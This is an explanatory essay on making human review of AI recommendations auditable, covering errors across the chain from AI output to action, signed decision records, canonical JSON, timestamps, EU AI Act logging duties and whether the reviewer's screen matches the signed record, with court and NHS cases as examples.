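# Matching the AI Recommendation a Reviewer Sees to Its Signed Record, and Recording the Human Decision

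## How an AI recommendation reaches a human decision, and where errors enter

Many organisations divide a decision between software and a person. An AI system proposes something for one case, such as a score, a next step or a drafted text, and an employee with authority over the case accepts, changes or rejects it. Benefits offices, hospitals, recruiters and some judges' chambers work this way. The *recommendation* is the proposal with its score, reasons and caveats, and the *reviewer* is the person who sees it and decides. The arrangement assumes that the reviewer approves the same text or number that somebody checked beforehand, and that the organisation then acts on that version, but few organisations write this assumption down. Between these steps the recommendation passes through drafts, databases and screens, and it can change at any of them.

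Two US federal courts lost track of document versions in the summer of 2025. On 30 June, the chambers of Julien Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case involving CorMedix. On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term order that keeps things as they are while a court considers a case) against a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools. Both contained fabricated material. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, people who did not appear in the case and fake quotes attributed to defendants. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, questioned both judges, who answered in October.

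Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, despite a chambers ban that staff had until then heard only by word of mouth. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant. In almost the same words, both judges then say that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but that an early draft went onto the docket, the court's public register of filings, without that review. Neither makes clear whether a reviewed version already existed when the draft was posted. Wingate writes of posting a draft "instead of a final one", which fits either possibility.

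So the review did not miss the fabrications. It never touched the text that went out.

Correcting the order in Mississippi then made the record less clear. Wingate removed the order from public view and replaced it on 23 July. The replacement carried a filing stamp of 20 July, although he had dated and signed it on 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. It still cited a 1974 appeals decision that appears not to exist, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted. "The order of 20 July" could now refer to either of two texts, and the public could open only one of them at that docket entry. Wingate removed the original because he did not want people without lawyers to cite a flawed opinion. He also points out that the replacement is noted on the docket and that the clerk's office keeps a copy of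 the original.

In October 2026 an appeals court threw out Wingate's later injunction in the same case and ordered that a new judge take over the case. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, recounts that Wingate had called the errors clerical and that the panel did not accept this. The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces passages in which the panel also objected that he had cut the invented facts out of the order without explaining why it should stand without them.

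Both judges have since added more checks. Wingate has a second clerk independently review every draft, with printouts of all cited cases attached to the final one. Neals has put his AI ban in writing and tightened his review. On 31 July 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) advised all court staff to verify everything an AI tool produces. These are sensible measures against bad drafts, but neither judge describes comparing the file going onto the docket with the file that passed review. Without that comparison, even a chambers with excellent reviewers could post the wrong file.

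A British case from the same month is a clearer example because a better version did exist. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool called Annie had summarised a document for his medical record around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". An NHS representative said that a member of staff had spotted the mistake and begun an updated version, but got distracted and saved the original. He added that a human must review every document before filing. A log entry confirming that a human had reviewed this document would have been accurate, even though the filed version still contained the false diagnoses.

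Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. That is fair, and a more accurate tool would have made this slip harmless, but the saved version would still not have been the one that was reviewed.

### The chain from claim to letter

In a constructed example, a benefits office uses an AI system to help its staff decide claims. The system gives claim 4417 a score of 0.596, and under the office's rules refusal starts at 0.600. The system recommends asking the claimant for more evidence, with the caveat that the March payslip is missing. When the reviewer opens the claim, the screen rounds the score to "0.60" and cuts off the caveat.

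A claim goes through nine steps to reach its outcome: input, AI output, validation, signing, storage, rendering, reading, decision and action. Each step can go wrong in its own ordinary ways.

*Input* covers whatever the system receives about the case. If a database query returns a zero where the claimant has earnings, the score will be wrong and every later step will use the wrong score. Such errors can spread widely before anyone notices. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites an error in QRisk2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, in which mistakes in mapping medical codes affected 270,000 people.

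The *AI output* can leave something out. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has collected errors by AI tools that write up medical consultations, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one summary that omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In the benefits office, the screen cut off the sentence about the March payslip. The reviewer would have missed the same information if the system had never mentioned the payslip, but the cause would then have to be looked for in the AI output rather than the screen.

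*Validation* means the checks that a recommendation must pass before a reviewer may see it. For claim 4417, the software could confirm that the claim exists, that the score is in the permitted range, and that the proposed step fits the office's thresholds. These checks catch malformed or contradictory output, but they will often pass a plausible score computed from a wrong input. They also apply only to the version they examined, and language models can give different answers to the same request. If the connection drops after a recommendation passes, and the software queries the model again instead of fetching the answer it already has, the new answer goes forward marked as passed even though only the first was checked.

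*Signing* is meant to tie the pass mark to one exact version, and it relies on two tools. One is a *digest*, a short string of characters that software computes from data to identify it. Anyone who applies the same method to the same data gets the same string, but changing 0.596 to 0.597 produces a completely different one. An office can therefore compare two long records by comparing their digests, provided that both sides write the data in exactly the same agreed format, called the *canonical form*. A digest alone is not enough, because whoever alters the record can also compute a new digest and store it beside the altered record.

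A *digital signature* deals with this. The signing software uses a secret key to compute a value from the data, usually from their digest, and other people can check that value with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly these data and nobody has altered them since. The check doesn't show whether the data are true. If the regenerated answer is substituted just before signing, the software will sign that answer and the signature will still pass the check.

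In *storage*, the signed recommendation becomes part of the *decision record*, the stored account of one recommendation and its validation. The office later links the reviewer's decision to this record. The typical fault at this stage is that the reviewer sees an outdated copy. The claimant sends in the March payslip and the system produces a new recommendation, but the reviewer's computer loads yesterday's from a temporary store. The old recommendation also has a valid signature, because it was genuine when it was signed.

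*Rendering* turns the stored data into what appears on a screen or page. It can fetch the wrong case, as when mixed-up digits put the recommendation for claim 4471 under the heading of claim 4417, again with a valid signature. It can also fetch the right case and show it badly, as happened with claim 4417. Somebody set the score field to two decimal places and made the caveat box too short. No stored value changed, and 0.596 rounds to 0.60. But the reviewer knows that refusal starts at 0.600 and sees a score that seems to have reached that threshold, next to a recommendation to ask for more evidence, with no indication of what evidence. The reviewer could reasonably conclude that the system was being lenient.

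Rounding at a threshold has also misled people in a parliamentary election. In the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, a party with less than 5% of the vote gets no seats in parliament (Weber-Wulff, 1992, *Rounding error changes Parliament makeup*). In the election of 5 April 1992, the Greens appeared to have exactly 5.0%. According to the University of Texas' *Disasters due to rounding error*, they had 4.97%, and the printout showed only two figures. The error was discovered after the results had been announced.

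*Reading* is the reviewer's own step, and the obvious fault here is inattention. The full caveat may be one click away, and the reviewer does not click. There is evidence, though, that competent reviewers notice when something on the screen is off, so that earlier faults matter less than they seem to. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. After the launch in August 2016, live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, and staff saw wrong scores in some cases, though most were only slightly wrong. Their decisions followed the correct score, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed one. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those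 whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

That is impressive, but staff only partly corrected for the tool's errors. The tool marked some calls for mandatory investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those that a correct calculation would not have marked. They could also check the score against the call itself and the county's files. The reviewer of claim 4417 has the claim file, but the screen cut off the sentence that would have prompted a busy person to look for the March payslip.

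At the *decision* link, a reviewer can reach the right conclusion but record the wrong one, as the NHS employee did by saving the original summary. *Action* is what the organisation does next, such as sending a letter, making a payment or posting an order on a docket. The typical error here is acting on a version the reviewer never approved. This happened with the two court orders, where each chambers posted a draft that had not gone through its review.

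All of these errors are accidental, but someone could also cause them deliberately. An employee who wants claim 4417 refused could edit the stored score, swap in another claimant's recommendation or shorten the caveat box. The reviewer could not tell this sabotage from a careless setting. A digest is enough to expose an accidental change, because the changed record no longer matches its stored digest. Someone tampering deliberately could recompute the digest, but a signature exposes changes by anyone who lacks the secret key. Neither detects a change made only to the software that draws the screen, because the signed record stays intact.

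### Two questions about claim 4417

For claim 4417, the screen did not show the recommendation that passed validation, and most offices would have trouble finding that out. Ordinary logs record that a system generated a recommendation and that a user approved it. TechTarget contrasts such an audit trail with a "decision trail", which would also include what the reviewer saw. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) similarly argues that six months after a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, many organisations can show the override but far fewer can show what was on the clinician's screen. Priem replied that nobody can reconstruct this afterwards unless something captured it at the time. These are practitioners' opinions, and "nobody" is probably too strong where an office has kept both the data and the exact display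 software. But the Allegheny study gives the argument some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault in the system, so they could not work out which scores it would have shown for earlier cases. They could study the period when the system was in use because the data included the scores that staff had seen.

Organisations have reasons to distort what a person decided and how much an AI contributed. In 2025 two staff members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, fed descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants and later maintained in court that the chatbot had only supplied "context". The court, which had the prompts and outputs, found instead that the staff had adopted ChatGPT's classifications and reasons as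 grounds for ending grant after grant, as *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts.

The benefits office may have much less information. If the reviewer refuses claim 4417, the "0.60" may have changed the decision, or the reviewer may have found something in the file that would have led to refusal without the AI. The AI's *influence* is the difference between what reviewers decide with a recommendation and what they would have decided without it. A log entry of "refused" does not show how much influence the AI had.

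## Writing and signing the decision record

The decision record is a provably unchanged copy of the recommendation that passed validation. Comparing it with the screen shows whether the reviewer of claim 4417 saw that recommendation. The office's software should write the record after validation and before the recommendation reaches the reviewer, because a record written later could repeat whatever the screen showed.

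### The fields for claim 4417

A score and a pass mark are not enough. For claim 4417, the record would need these fields:

| Field | Content for claim 4417 | What the office loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 4417, plus a unique number for the record itself | The recommendation can turn up under claim 4471 and still look genuine |
| Input digests | One digest for each document and database answer that the model received | Nobody can tell whether the model worked from the claimant's real earnings or from a mistaken zero |
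| Model and policy versions | The exact model, its instructions, and the rules under which refusal starts at 0.600 | If the office later moves the threshold, 0.596 no longer explains the recommendation |
| Full recommendation | The score 0.596, the proposal to ask for more evidence, the reasons, and the caveat about the March payslip | Nobody can show that the screen rounded the score and cut off the caveat |
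| Validation result | Each check by name and version, with its outcome | "Passed" could stand for a dozen checks or for none |
| Time | When the model answered and when validation finished | Nobody can place the recommendation before or after the claimant's latest letter |
| Expiry | A date, or an event such as the arrival of a new document | Yesterday's recommendation stays usable after the payslip arrives |
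| Limits | A statement that the record does not cover the screen, the reviewer's decision or the letter | A later reader may take the record as proof that somebody saw the caveat |

An input digest lets the office confirm that a document is the one the model received. The office can't recover a discarded document from its digest, so it has to keep the documents as long as the record. A digest can also reveal the data behind it when that data has few possible values. A score between 0.000 and 1.000, for example, has only 1,001 possible values, so anyone who finds its bare digest can compute the digests of all 1,001 and see which matches. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, a proposed open format for records of single AI decisions, warns against this kind of guessing. Mixing a secret random value into the data before computing the digest prevents it.

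*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control layer for hospital tasks such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. The layer takes a digest of the patient data before the AI proposes anything, to establish what data the AI had. In the benefits office, the same step would stop anyone from adding the March payslip to the file afterwards and blaming the model for overlooking it.

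The policy version needs similar care. Abak concedes that an AIREP record can name a policy without preserving its text. Without that text, nobody can reliably re-run the decision under the rules that applied at the time. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, that computes the digest from the policy's source text and then runs the policy from that same text. As long as the software is intact, nobody can record a check as using the March rules when it used the April rules.

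The office also needs a record when a recommendation fails validation. In *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Bradley B (2026) complains that very few systems keep a record of what they refused and almost none sign it. Suppose the model's first three answers for claim 4417 contradict the office's thresholds and the fourth passes. If the office doesn't record the failures, an auditor sees only the pass and can't tell that the model got the case wrong three times.

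### Four events, four records

The record includes the field on limits because people read more into a log entry than it supports. Someone summarising the case a year later can easily turn "letter approved" into "letter sent". Abak designed AIREP around this problem, with a separate kind of record for each of four kinds of event: Decision, Control, Execution and Effect.

If the reviewer of claim 4417 agrees to ask for more evidence, the Decision record would report that the letter may go out. This type of record reports a ruling, such as release, block or pass to a human. A Control record reports that the case system sent the instruction or that the letter service received it. An Execution record reports that the letter service posted the letter, failed to post it or held it back. An Effect record reports what somebody observed afterwards, such as the claimant confirming that the letter arrived.

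None of these implies the next. The case system can approve a letter and crash before sending the instruction, the letter service can receive the instruction and run out of paper, and the post can lose the letter. Even if the claimant confirms that the letter arrived, that doesn't show that the office was right to ask for more evidence.

AIREP also has separate fields for the digests of the action somebody authorised and the action the system carried out. Comparing them would show that the office posted a different letter from the one it approved. If nobody had approved any version, as may have happened with the two US court orders, there would be no digest to compare. Abak's software reports missing evidence as missing, never as a pass.

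AIREP is experimental. One outside developer has written software that produces records for an older version, and another has written software that checks records for the current one, so outside software has not yet been shown to both produce and check records for the current version. An office can store the four events separately in an ordinary database without adopting the format.

### Complete records can still be false

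Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from the person who reads the record later and has nothing else except the items it cites. That person should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, derive it again and challenge it. Brandes argues that this takes answers to ten questions:

1. What did somebody assert, and who was it?
2. Why was the matter not settled already?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
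4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long is it valid?
7. What does that status not establish?
8. What has to stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can anyone derive the decision again, and which parts are unrepeatable?
10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

The test for each question is whether the reader can still do all four things with only the other nine answered. By this standard, the fields for claim 4417 are missing the reason the claim needed a person's judgement and information on where the claimant can appeal. The office would have to add both when it links the reviewer's decision. The fields should also include a note that the model may give a different score if run again.

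Brandes then examined how much of this a program can check. The usual automatic test is schema validation, in which a program compares a record with a template of required fields and data types. Brandes made 164 defective variants, each with one fault, from three invented records about a disputed dataset label, a campaign image and a change to a clinical-trial registry. Schema validation rejected the 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. Of those 113, 60 had an important field left empty, 23 lacked a field specific to the subject, and 30 had parts that contradicted each other, such as a rule that relied on evidence the record did not list.

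Brandes acknowledges that the split between 51 and 113 results from how the variants were built, so it does not estimate how often schema validation fails on real records.

Brandes emptied every field the template allowed to be empty, and the result still counted as valid, although it named no claim, rule, limits or route of challenge.

Three further checks, which look for empty answers, missing subject-specific fields and contradictions, catch the remaining variants. Brandes then wrote a false record that passed all four checks. In the disputed dataset label case, one annotator and a model had disagreed with the majority. The false record said that both had agreed, left out the remaining doubt and called the decision unanimous. Every field was filled in, and nothing in the record was contradictory. Checks that read only the record give the same result for a true record and a false one of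 the same form, so a more sophisticated check of this kind would not help. Someone would have to compare the record with the annotation platform's log, which the person who settled the dispute did not write.

A truthful record of a wrong decision is easier to deal with. If claim 4417's record showed a score of 0.612 and a proposal to ask for more evidence, any reader could compare the score with the 0.600 threshold and spot the mistake.

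People also enter filler in required fields. Brandes examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained, as EU law requires, why they had restricted content or accounts. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for facts. Another admitted that it had copied the decision date into the field for the content's date so that the upload would go through. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes checked. Still, a benefits office that makes "reasons" compulsory should expect some filler and have somebody read a selection of the entries.

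### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires far less detail. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, these logs are meant to help detect risks and substantial changes to the system, and to help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must cover the start and end of each session, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act leaves the choice of fields for a benefits claim largely open.

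Article 19 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, here the benefits office. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) explains, and other laws may require longer. A benefits appeal can easily last more than six months, so the office would be wise to keep its logs beyond the minimum.

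These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include access to essential services. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

Two draft technical standards should eventually supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. The German standards body DIN also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The text of prEN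 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The European standards bodies have allowed themselves to skip the final vote if the comment round goes well, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes. Publication would still not be the last step. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If everything runs to schedule, that leaves about six months for the review before the December 2027 deadline, so an office that is building its records now cannot wait for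 the standards.

The drafts may not specify whether logs must record what the user's screen displayed. According to VDE's summary of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, human interventions trigger a log entry, and entries contain error details, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The summary does not mention screen contents.

### Sealing the record, step by step

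Article 12 doesn't mention tampering either. A Help Net Security article by someone developing a log-signing tool argues that logs have no value as evidence if they could have been altered unnoticed. That goes too far, since courts routinely accept ordinary business records. But people do edit records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners that includes an account of records changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards. Sealing is meant to make such edits visible.

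It begins with the exact bytes. Two programs in the benefits office might write the same facts in JSON, a common text format for structured data, like this:

```
{"score":0.5960,"claim":4417}
{"claim":4417,"score":0.596}
```

A program that reads JSON gets the same claim number and score from either line. But the bytes differ from the third character on, and one line is 29 bytes long and the other 28. Their digests would therefore differ, and a verifier would wrongly report tampering.

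RFC 8785, an internet specification for a canonical form of JSON, removes these differences. It puts the field names in a fixed order, deletes spaces between fields, and writes each number in the shortest way that preserves its value in the computer's standard 64-bit format. Sorting puts `claim` before `score`, and the number rule turns 0.5960 into 0.596. Both lines therefore become `{"claim":4417,"score":0.596}` and have the same digest.

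In offices with long case numbers, two claimants could end up sharing a number, because the 64-bit format cannot represent every whole number above roughly nine quadrillion. For example, it stores 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. Storing case numbers as text avoids this. Repeated fields are also ambiguous. Given `{"score":0.596,"score":0.612}`, some programs keep the first score and others the last. Abak has the software reject such a file in its raw form, before any program picks a value.

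The outside developer who wrote software for the older version of AIREP found more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign, and the alternatives failed the official checks.

Next, the software computes the digest with SHA-256, a standard method that turns data of any length into 256 bits. AIREP's calculation, slightly simplified, is

$$\text{digest} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{label} \,\|\, \text{line break} \,\|\, \text{canonical form of the record})$$

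where ‖ means joining the parts end to end. The label contains the format version and the kind of record, so nobody can reuse the digest of a Decision record for an Execution record. The calculation leaves out the record's own digest and signature, which do not exist yet.

The signing software then signs the digest with Ed25519, a widely used signature method. Whoever checks the signature must obtain the public key separately from the record, because a forger could rewrite the record, sign it with a new key, and enclose the matching public key. AIREP and RuntimeGuard-AI therefore don't accept a key merely because it came with the record.

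The time of signing also matters. Bradley B points out that some systems sign a record only when somebody retrieves it. If the office did this with claim 4417, the signature would show what the database contained on the day of the audit, which may differ from what it contained when the reviewer decided.

Each record also includes the digest of the record before it. If somebody later changes the previous record, its digest changes and no longer matches the one stored in claim 4417's record. To hide the edit, they would have to rebuild and re-sign every later record, which only an insider with the key can do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this insider risk in ClinGuard, whose chain stays inside the hospital. They say that checking the chain exposes later edits but cannot by itself stop privileged staff from deleting the most recent records.

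An outside timestamp makes it much harder for the office to backdate a replacement record. Under a procedure called RFC 3161, the office sends a digest of the record to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority learns nothing readable about the claimant. Dates that an organisation writes itself are weaker evidence. The replacement court order in Mississippi, for example, carried a filing stamp dated two days before the judge's signature. Timestamps also help if a key leaks. If somebody copies the office's key in October and the office only learns of it in December, the thief can put any date on a forged record, but an outside timestamp from September still shows that a record existed before the theft.

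The office can use one timestamp for a whole batch of records. Software combines the records' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until a single digest remains, a structure known as a Merkle tree. Beshane built and signed such a batch of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. For *Mandato*, an unfinished control system for AI agents, Racioppi (2026) plans to give each batch a qualified timestamp, which carries a presumption of integrity under EU law. But whoever runs the log can still suppress or rewrite the newest records until the next timestamp. With daily timestamps, an employee might have until the evening to alter claim 4417's record. Hourly timestamps would reduce that window to an hour at most, but they cost more.

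Two matching records may not show which event came first. The office could send a letter in the morning and write a matching approval at noon. Bradley B suggests that the system create an unpredictable single-use code at the moment of decision and that the next system act only if it receives that code. If the letter service records the code, the letter cannot have gone out before the approval. The code also needs an expiry date, or an approval from March could release a letter in October.

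### Who should hold the signing key

The company that runs the model could sign each answer before sending it. This would protect the answer on its way to the office and prevent staff from inventing one. But the company doesn't know which answers have been validated, so an answer regenerated after a dropped connection would carry a valid signature without having gone through the checks.

For most offices, the validation service is the natural signer because it can sign exactly the bytes it has just checked, so a regenerated answer cannot replace the checked one before signing. However, it relies on the host to identify the model that produced the answer, and it is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. Help Net Security recommends keeping the signing key away from the AI agent whose actions are signed with it. It also makes sense to keep the key away from administrators who can edit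 claims.

A more ambitious option is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's administrators. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Such an agency wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but rejected applicants want evidence that the agency applied the criteria it had adopted.

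In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes a manifest, a signed list with digests of the approved model, criteria and instructions. When an application arrives, software takes a digest of the original file, removes hidden text and metadata that might manipulate the model, logs anything suspicious, and takes a digest of the cleaned version. The processor then takes a digest of the code, model and criteria it has loaded, and signs that digest with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The model scores the application inside the protected area. Before the scores leave, the software signs them with a key it created there for that session.

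The resulting *attested evaluation bundle* contains the scores, the digests, the signed measurement and an outside timestamp. An auditor can use it to check that the agency scored the file the applicant submitted, that the machine loaded the approved model and criteria, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. A human panel still makes the funding decision and records it separately.

The bundle does not show that the scores are any good. Relying on it also means trusting the processor's manufacturer and whoever keeps the manifest. An agency that keeps its own manifest can approve poor criteria and then prove that it followed them. Bicakci reports no measurements of speed or cost. For claim 4417, the bundle also seals the model's output before the office runs its own checks, so the office would have to run its validation inside the protected area too or have the validation service add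 a second signature. For a benefits office, a validation service with a well-guarded key is probably a better starting point.

### Waiting until the record is on disk

When a program saves a file, the operating system often holds the data in memory and writes them to disk later. If the power fails before then, the data are lost. The reviewer of claim 4417 might already have read the recommendation and refused the claim, and the office would have no record of what the system had recommended. The system should therefore wait until the disk confirms that the record has been written before it shows the recommendation.

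Beshane measured what this costs on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, with four parallel workers and requests of 2,048 bytes:

| What the system does before it answers | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy and keeps no record | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Writes and signs a record without waiting for the disk | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Waits until the disk has the record's data | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
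| Waits until the disk has the data and the file's details | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk makes each request about 113 times slower than signing without waiting. Extra workers do not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Going from one worker to eight raised the median wait from about 4 milliseconds to 32, while throughput stayed near 243 records per second.

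This hardly matters for a benefits office. At 240 records per second, the office could handle more than 860,000 recommendations an hour, and no reviewer will notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A payment company that screens thousands of transactions a second would have a harder choice about whether to wait for the disk. Each signed receipt in Beshane's prototype records whether the system waited.

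The prototype also handles dropped connections. If the software repeats a request with the same identifier and content, the prototype returns the original decision. If the content has changed, it rejects the request, so a regenerated answer to claim 4417 could not take over the identifier of the answer that passed. If a write fails, the prototype stops to avoid leaving a gap in the numbering. An office that copied this rule would need a plan for deciding claims without the AI while the system is stopped.

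These measurements come from one prototype on one machine, and the figures will differ on other disks. Beshane's earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI reported performance that the released software did not reproduce, and the new version drops that design. A building fire could still destroy a record kept on one disk, so the office needs copies elsewhere.

### What a signature leaves unproved

Even if the office does all this, the signature on claim 4417's record won't show whether the score was computed from a mistaken zero. An employee with access to the key could also have invented the whole record.

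The signature does not show that the named model produced the score, either. Beshane removed a cryptographic component from the earlier design because it had no connection to what the model or the policy software had done. Protected hardware narrows this gap but requires trusting its manufacturer. Whoever holds the key can also keep two versions of the chain and show each auditor a different one. This can be detected only if the auditors compare what they were shown or an outside party keeps a copy of the latest digest. Signatures also cannot solve the problem of records that nobody wrote.

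And the screen can still show "0.60" and half a caveat, whatever the signed record contains.

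## Displaying the recommendation from the signed record

Developers of electronic signatures faced claim 4417's problem in the 1990s. A person signing a contract on a computer reads a page on the screen, but the computer signs a file, and the two can differ. In 1998 Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the property such a system should have. Landrock founded Cryptomathic, which sells signing software. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, a system has this property if it can demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and lets the signer sign only a document that hasn't been tampered with.

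The idea also appears in XML Signature, a standard for signing data in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data much as JSON does. In the standard's security section, the web standards body W3C advises signing only what a person sees or otherwise perceives. If a signature should convey someone's judgement or consent, it should cover, as exactly as practical, the information presented to that person. The W3C also advises people and programs that later rely on the signature to work from the data it covers, not from an earlier version.

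A benefits office needs both rules at different moments. The validation service signs the recommendation before any reviewer opens the claim, so the screen has to show what the service signed. When the reviewer accepts or refuses, the office has to link that decision to the page the reviewer saw.

"What you see is what you sign" cannot be literally true. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase intrinsically wrong because a signer never sees the bits of a file, only one possible representation of them. Showing people the raw bits, which Scheibelhofer (2001) had already considered in *What You See Is What You Sign*, does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose what a one and a zero look like. Scheibelhofer instead required only that different presentations of the same document convey the same meaning.

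By this standard, "0.60" is a bad way to show claim 4417's score, because it means something different to the reviewer.

### Why a valid signature misses a faulty screen

Two separate operations take place when the reviewer opens the claim:

$$\text{verify}(\text{record},\ \text{signature},\ \text{public key}) \rightarrow \text{valid or invalid}$$

$$\text{render}(\text{record},\ \text{template},\ \text{software},\ \text{window size}) \rightarrow \text{page}$$

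The *template* is the file that sets which fields appear on the page, where they appear, and in what format. The first operation uses neither the template nor the page, so the signature would still be valid if somebody shrank the caveat box until the caveat was no longer visible.

When rounded to two decimal places, every score from 0.596 to 0.604 appears as "0.60". Four of these scores are below the refusal threshold and five reach it, so the reviewer cannot tell from the screen whether the score reaches the threshold.

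Signed documents have the same weakness. Alsaid and Mitchell point out that the signature on a document with dynamic content can remain valid even when a later reader sees something different from what the signer saw. Scheibelhofer gives the example of a macro, a small program inside a document, that shows different information at different times. A simpler case is white text on a white background, which a person can sign without seeing it.

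### What to sign besides the data

The simplest option is to sign only the data and have one fixed program draw every page. The record stays small, other software can read it, and an improvement to the layout takes effect everywhere at once. But the signature does not protect the layout. *Verifiable Credential Rendering Methods v1.0* (Sporny, Zagidulin and colleagues, 2026), a draft W3C standard, describes this risk for verifiable credentials, which are signed digital documents such as a degree certificate on a phone. If the displaying software chooses the layout, it can leave out statements, relabel fields or drop the validity dates, so that the reader misunderstands an authentic document. Mobile driving licences under the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 leave the layout to the displaying software.

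The danger is smaller in a benefits office, which controls both the records and the display program. But if a developer updates the program in June, claim 4417 may look different from how it looked in March, and the office can reconstruct the March page only if it kept the March version of the program.

Signing the template along with the data removes that uncertainty about the layout. W3C suggests this in the XML Signature standard and warns that if the template is in a separate file, the signature must also cover that file's contents. Otherwise somebody could change the page without invalidating the signature. Sporny and colleagues use a digest for this. The credential points to a template and can include its digest, which the display program checks against the template before combining the template with the data. The digest is optional, however, and W3C notes in a threat model for the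 draft that updating a template without one changes how earlier credentials look.

In Scheibelhofer's older design, a trusted authority signs each template to certify that it suits one type of document on one type of device. A ministry could certify the template for sales contracts, and then not even the contract's author could influence its appearance. But an office with six kinds of recommendation and three kinds of screen would need eighteen templates, and it would have to test and sign new ones after every change. Mistakes are also harder to fix, because the office must sign every open recommendation again with the corrected template. If the signed template shows only two decimal places, the page will still display "0.60".

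The simplest template in the W3C draft contains no code. Each field on the page points to one value in the data, and the software copies that value across. The template has no instruction for rounding 0.596. But the app that receives the copied values controls their layout, so it could still cut off the caveat. Another type of template can run code to support conditional fields, lists of varying length and number formats. The code runs in a sealed-off part of the page that cannot load anything from the network. The current draft dates from 13 October 2026 and carries a warning that it is not fit for production.

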